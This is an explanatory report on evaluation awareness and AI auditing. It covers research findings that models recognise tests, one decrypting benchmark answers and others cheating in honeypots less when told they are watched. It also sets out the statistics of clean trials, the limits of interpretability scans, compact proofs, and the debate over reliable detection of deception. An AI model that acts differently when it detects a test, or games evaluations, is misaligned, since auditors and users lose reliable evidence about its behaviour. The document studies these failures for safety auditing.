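Much of the internal work concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. Sometimes this recognition is obvious. While taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Opus 4.6 identified the test and decrypted the answers, according to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026). *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Meta's Muse Spark named two testing organisations in its reasoning and called scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning situations that testers build to tempt a model into misbehaving.

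Early measurements of whether models know they are being tested, such as those by Apollo Research (2025), included monitoring what models wrote in their reasoning. Tools that examine a model's internals suggest that this misses many cases. For Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found unstated awareness at rates above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those ten the model never stated it. The rate in ordinary coding sessions was 4%, some of which may be false alarms. A rate of 6% on a test is therefore barely different from the rate in ordinary work.

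The contrast was sharper for Mythos Preview. Anthropic removed scenarios that mentioned testing and checked each of the model's turns for awareness of being tested. It found such awareness, mostly unstated, in 7.6% of audit turns, and another 9.4% were unclear. In transcripts of coding work inside the company, the figure was only seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%. Results from a separate probe matched these judgements only weakly, so the exact rates are uncertain. High-stakes real work might also trigger more false alarms than routine coding.

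Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In audits of this model, an AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the tools' output connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that 43% of the transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

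The April figure of 7.6% counts turns, while the November figure of 43% counts whole transcripts and uses a different scale, so the difference doesn't show that awareness rose. If each turn independently had a 7.6% chance of showing awareness, a ten-turn conversation would have a 55% chance of showing it at least once.

cheema makes two criticisms. The card's wording leaves it unclear how common awareness was, and Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how it changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The second is the more serious. A judge's statement that awareness shaped a choice is a causal claim based on tools that read activations, and the CHIVE results suggest treating such claims as leads. Even if the claim is right, the model might have refused a harmful request because it recognised a test, or might have refused anyway and merely noted the test in passing.

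### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The direct way to measure the effect is to change what the model is told about the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) does this with a honeypot in which models often cheat. Adding one sentence telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

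The experiment is small, covering one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Real tests are also rarely so obvious. On a separate task, where the scoring system was flawed but not designed as a trap, Fable 5.2 still cheated. An auditor who relied on honeypots could therefore judge the model too favourably.

Recognition can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models at OpenAI in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured raised its success rate substantially, and giving it an incorrect objective lowered it.

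This may help to explain peralice's result, since the added sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured. According to Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, Google DeepMind's researchers similarly found that Gemini acted unethically more often when it interpreted an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a hacking challenge. An auditor therefore can't correct a test score by assuming that awareness of being tested always improves it.

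Developers may find it hard to train away a model's awareness of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a short training run in which this awareness rose even though researchers had removed every example that mentioned being tested.

### What outside evaluators could see

Outside evaluators have had much less to work with than Anthropic's own teams. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests advanced models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 difficult software tasks through the ordinary API and received a little other information. It had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 with the model's reasoning visible, along with scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. For Mythos 5.2, METR again relied on querying the model and on information from Anthropic.

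These evaluations addressed how much the models could speed up AI research. METR states in its summary for Opus 5.5 that it did not try to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

METR has had more access when reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. For Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report*, it received all the redacted text. For a later review, it received five redacted passages, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Access to documents lets a reviewer check the company's argument but not repeat its measurements. After reviewing the report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR rated its agreement that the model could not hide misaligned goals as "Uncertain", according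 to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*. One reason was that honeypots reveal less about a model that can recognise them.

### What 3,000 clean trials show

Suppose an auditor tests the bank's chatbot in 3,000 conversations and it never steers a customer towards an unsuitable loan. If p is the true rate of such failures and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

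If a model fails each independent trial with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials is (1 − p)^3000, which equals 5% when p is about 0.001. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, the auditor would see at least one failure at least 95% of the time. An auditor who sees none can therefore report, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In general, n trials without a failure give a 95% upper limit of roughly 3/n on the failure rate.

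At a failure rate just under that limit of 1 in 1,000, a chatbot could still mislead almost 1,000 customers in a million conversations. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. A test of 3,000 trials would have only a 3% chance of revealing a failure that occurs at a rate of 1 in 100,000.

The trials must also be independent. If the auditor wrote 30 scenarios and ran each 100 times, and the chatbot always behaved the same way within a scenario, the test would contain only 30 independent trials and the limit would be almost 10%.

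A more serious assumption is that the model acts in tests as it does in use. Suppose it recognises 43% of the tests and behaves well in all of those, regardless of how it would treat real customers. Only 1,710 trials remain informative, and the limit on the failure rate rises to about 1 in 570. This limit assumes that the unrecognised tests are typical. If the model recognises every test involving a vulnerable customer, the auditor has no informative trials of that kind and cannot set a limit on the failure rate for those customers.

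A model could also misbehave so rarely that a test would probably miss it. To check for this ability, Anthropic instructed models to take a harmless action 1% of the time, or about 40 times in 4,000 samples. Without help in making random choices, Mythos Preview and two earlier models never took the action. When the prompt suggested a way to make random choices, Mythos Preview took the action 18 times. In April, then, models seemed unable to hide misbehavior in this way without help.

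### Whether looking inside avoids the problem

Tools that examine a model's internals provide evidence that does not depend entirely on its outward behaviour. But to support a claim that a model has no hidden objective, an auditor needs to know how often the tool detects hidden objectives in models that have them.

Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that the search never raises a false alarm. The table shows the probability the auditor should assign to a hidden objective after the search finds nothing.

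| Share of hidden objectives the search finds | Suspicion after a clean search |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 15% | 8.6% |
| 58% | 4.5% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

The 15% is the top of the success-rate range for agents that used an NLA without training data in the game based on reward-model biases. The 58% is the best average success rate in AuditBench, from a black-box tool. Both rates are for finding planted flaws, so nobody knows which row applies to a real model.

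One reason for doubt is that NLAs and SAEs reconstruct activations incompletely, and a rare but important concept could lie in the part they miss. In one real case, Anthropic tried to use SAEs to measure grader awareness in Mythos 5 and couldn't, either because the SAEs had no suitable features or because the team could not identify them. An auditor with only SAEs might have reported no sign of grader awareness.

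Sampling can also miss rare ideas. If an idea is present at five tokens in a 5,000-token transcript, a random sample of 50 tokens has about a 5% chance of including any of them. Probes can cover every token, but they detect only properties that somebody has already named.

Internal tools may be more useful for checking the assumption behind the behavioural tests. Researchers can suppress a model's representation of being tested and rerun the tests. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* applies this approach to open-weight models, and Anthropic has used it in its own audits. The original results were too favourable if behaviour gets worse, and become more credible if it stays the same, although the model may still have some awareness of being tested.

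### Proofs from a model's weights

A mathematical proof about a model's weights could cover inputs nobody tested, and it would hold whether or not the model recognised that it was being tested. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list.

The simplest proof runs the model on every possible input and counts the correct answers. With four numbers, each between 0 and 63, there are 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. A computer can check that many, but the number grows too quickly with input length for this to work on a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens.

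An explanation of how the model works can shorten the proof. These transformers pay more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most attention. A program can therefore use the weights to calculate how much more attention the largest number gets than the others, and how reliably the model copies it. The program can cover many lists at once by assuming the worst case for the details it skips. The result is a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

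Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. Proof is also a strict test of an explanation, because a wrong account of the mechanism yields a weak guarantee or none.

The main obstacle is noise in the weights that no explanation accounts for. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 points, and 100 unexplained terms can each shift the lead by up to 0.1 in either direction. In practice the shifts would mostly cancel out, but without more information about the terms, a proof must allow for all 100 reducing the lead, by a total of 10 points, so it cannot guarantee the answer. In larger models, such errors accumulate through many layers.

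A proof also needs an exact statement to prove. "Picks the largest number" is easy to define, but nobody has a comparable definition of "has no hidden objective". Compact proofs show that a guarantee is possible in principle for a small model and a precise task, but they cannot yet be used to certify a chatbot.

### Whether a reliable scan is possible

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes the most hopeful position. Amodei wants something like a brain scan for AI that would have a high chance of revealing problems such as a tendency to deceive, and he says Anthropic aims to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Developers would use the scan alongside training, much as a doctor uses one to diagnose an illness and then check the treatment. Such a scan would be useful because a model trained to behave well in tests might still have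 a flaw that only independent evidence could reveal.

Amodei cites an exercise in which teams found a planted flaw, partly with interpretability tools. The later auditing games give less support for a reliable scan, since success often depended on access to the training data, and agents without it missed most objectives. Tools have improved since 2025, but published success rates are still far too low for a reliable scan.

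Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that neither internal nor behavioural methods are likely to detect deception with high reliability. Interpretability tools make errors and miss things, so failing to find deception can't establish that there is none. Nanda still considers the tools worth having as one layer of defence among several, because a deceptive model would have to get past every layer.

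Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) developed this into a research programme in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on specific safety problems, and they measure progress on tasks with checkable results. They also recommend trying simple methods first. One of their examples is Anthropic's use of steering to suppress evaluation awareness. One could object that tools useful for today's problems may not produce the deeper understanding that a claim of absence requires. The pragmatic reply is that complete understanding may never be possible, but auditors can already use layers of imperfect evidence.

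Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, reject the programme more broadly. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by tracking molecules. A model's weights can take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could compress its behaviour into an explanation short enough to grasp. A summary, they argue, would lose the unusual cases, where many of the dangers lie. They also argue that a decade of work has produced repeated excitement and almost no lasting returns. In one study of a 70-billion-weight model, months of effort yielded a partial account of one task that worked less well when the task's format changed.

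Parts of this record are less damning than the article suggests. It counts saliency maps as a failure because some barely changed when researchers randomised a model's weights, but plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed that test. It also says that DeepMind deprioritised mechanistic interpretability, when the team had lowered the priority only of its work on SAEs. And it was published before NLAs were used to trace Opus 4.6's language switches to faulty data.

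Hendrycks and Hiscott favour looking inside models through representation engineering, which reads and changes broad patterns of activity without explaining each part. Hendrycks helped to develop the method. Anthropic's steering against grader awareness works in much the same way, so the two sides disagree more about whether to pursue a detailed account of the mechanism than about which methods are useful in practice.

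Their argument about compression is strongest against claims that something is absent from a network. A short explanation can be enough for one behaviour, as it was for the curve detectors, because it can leave out the rest of the network. An auditor who wants to rule out a hidden objective has to account for the whole network, since the objective might be in any part of it.
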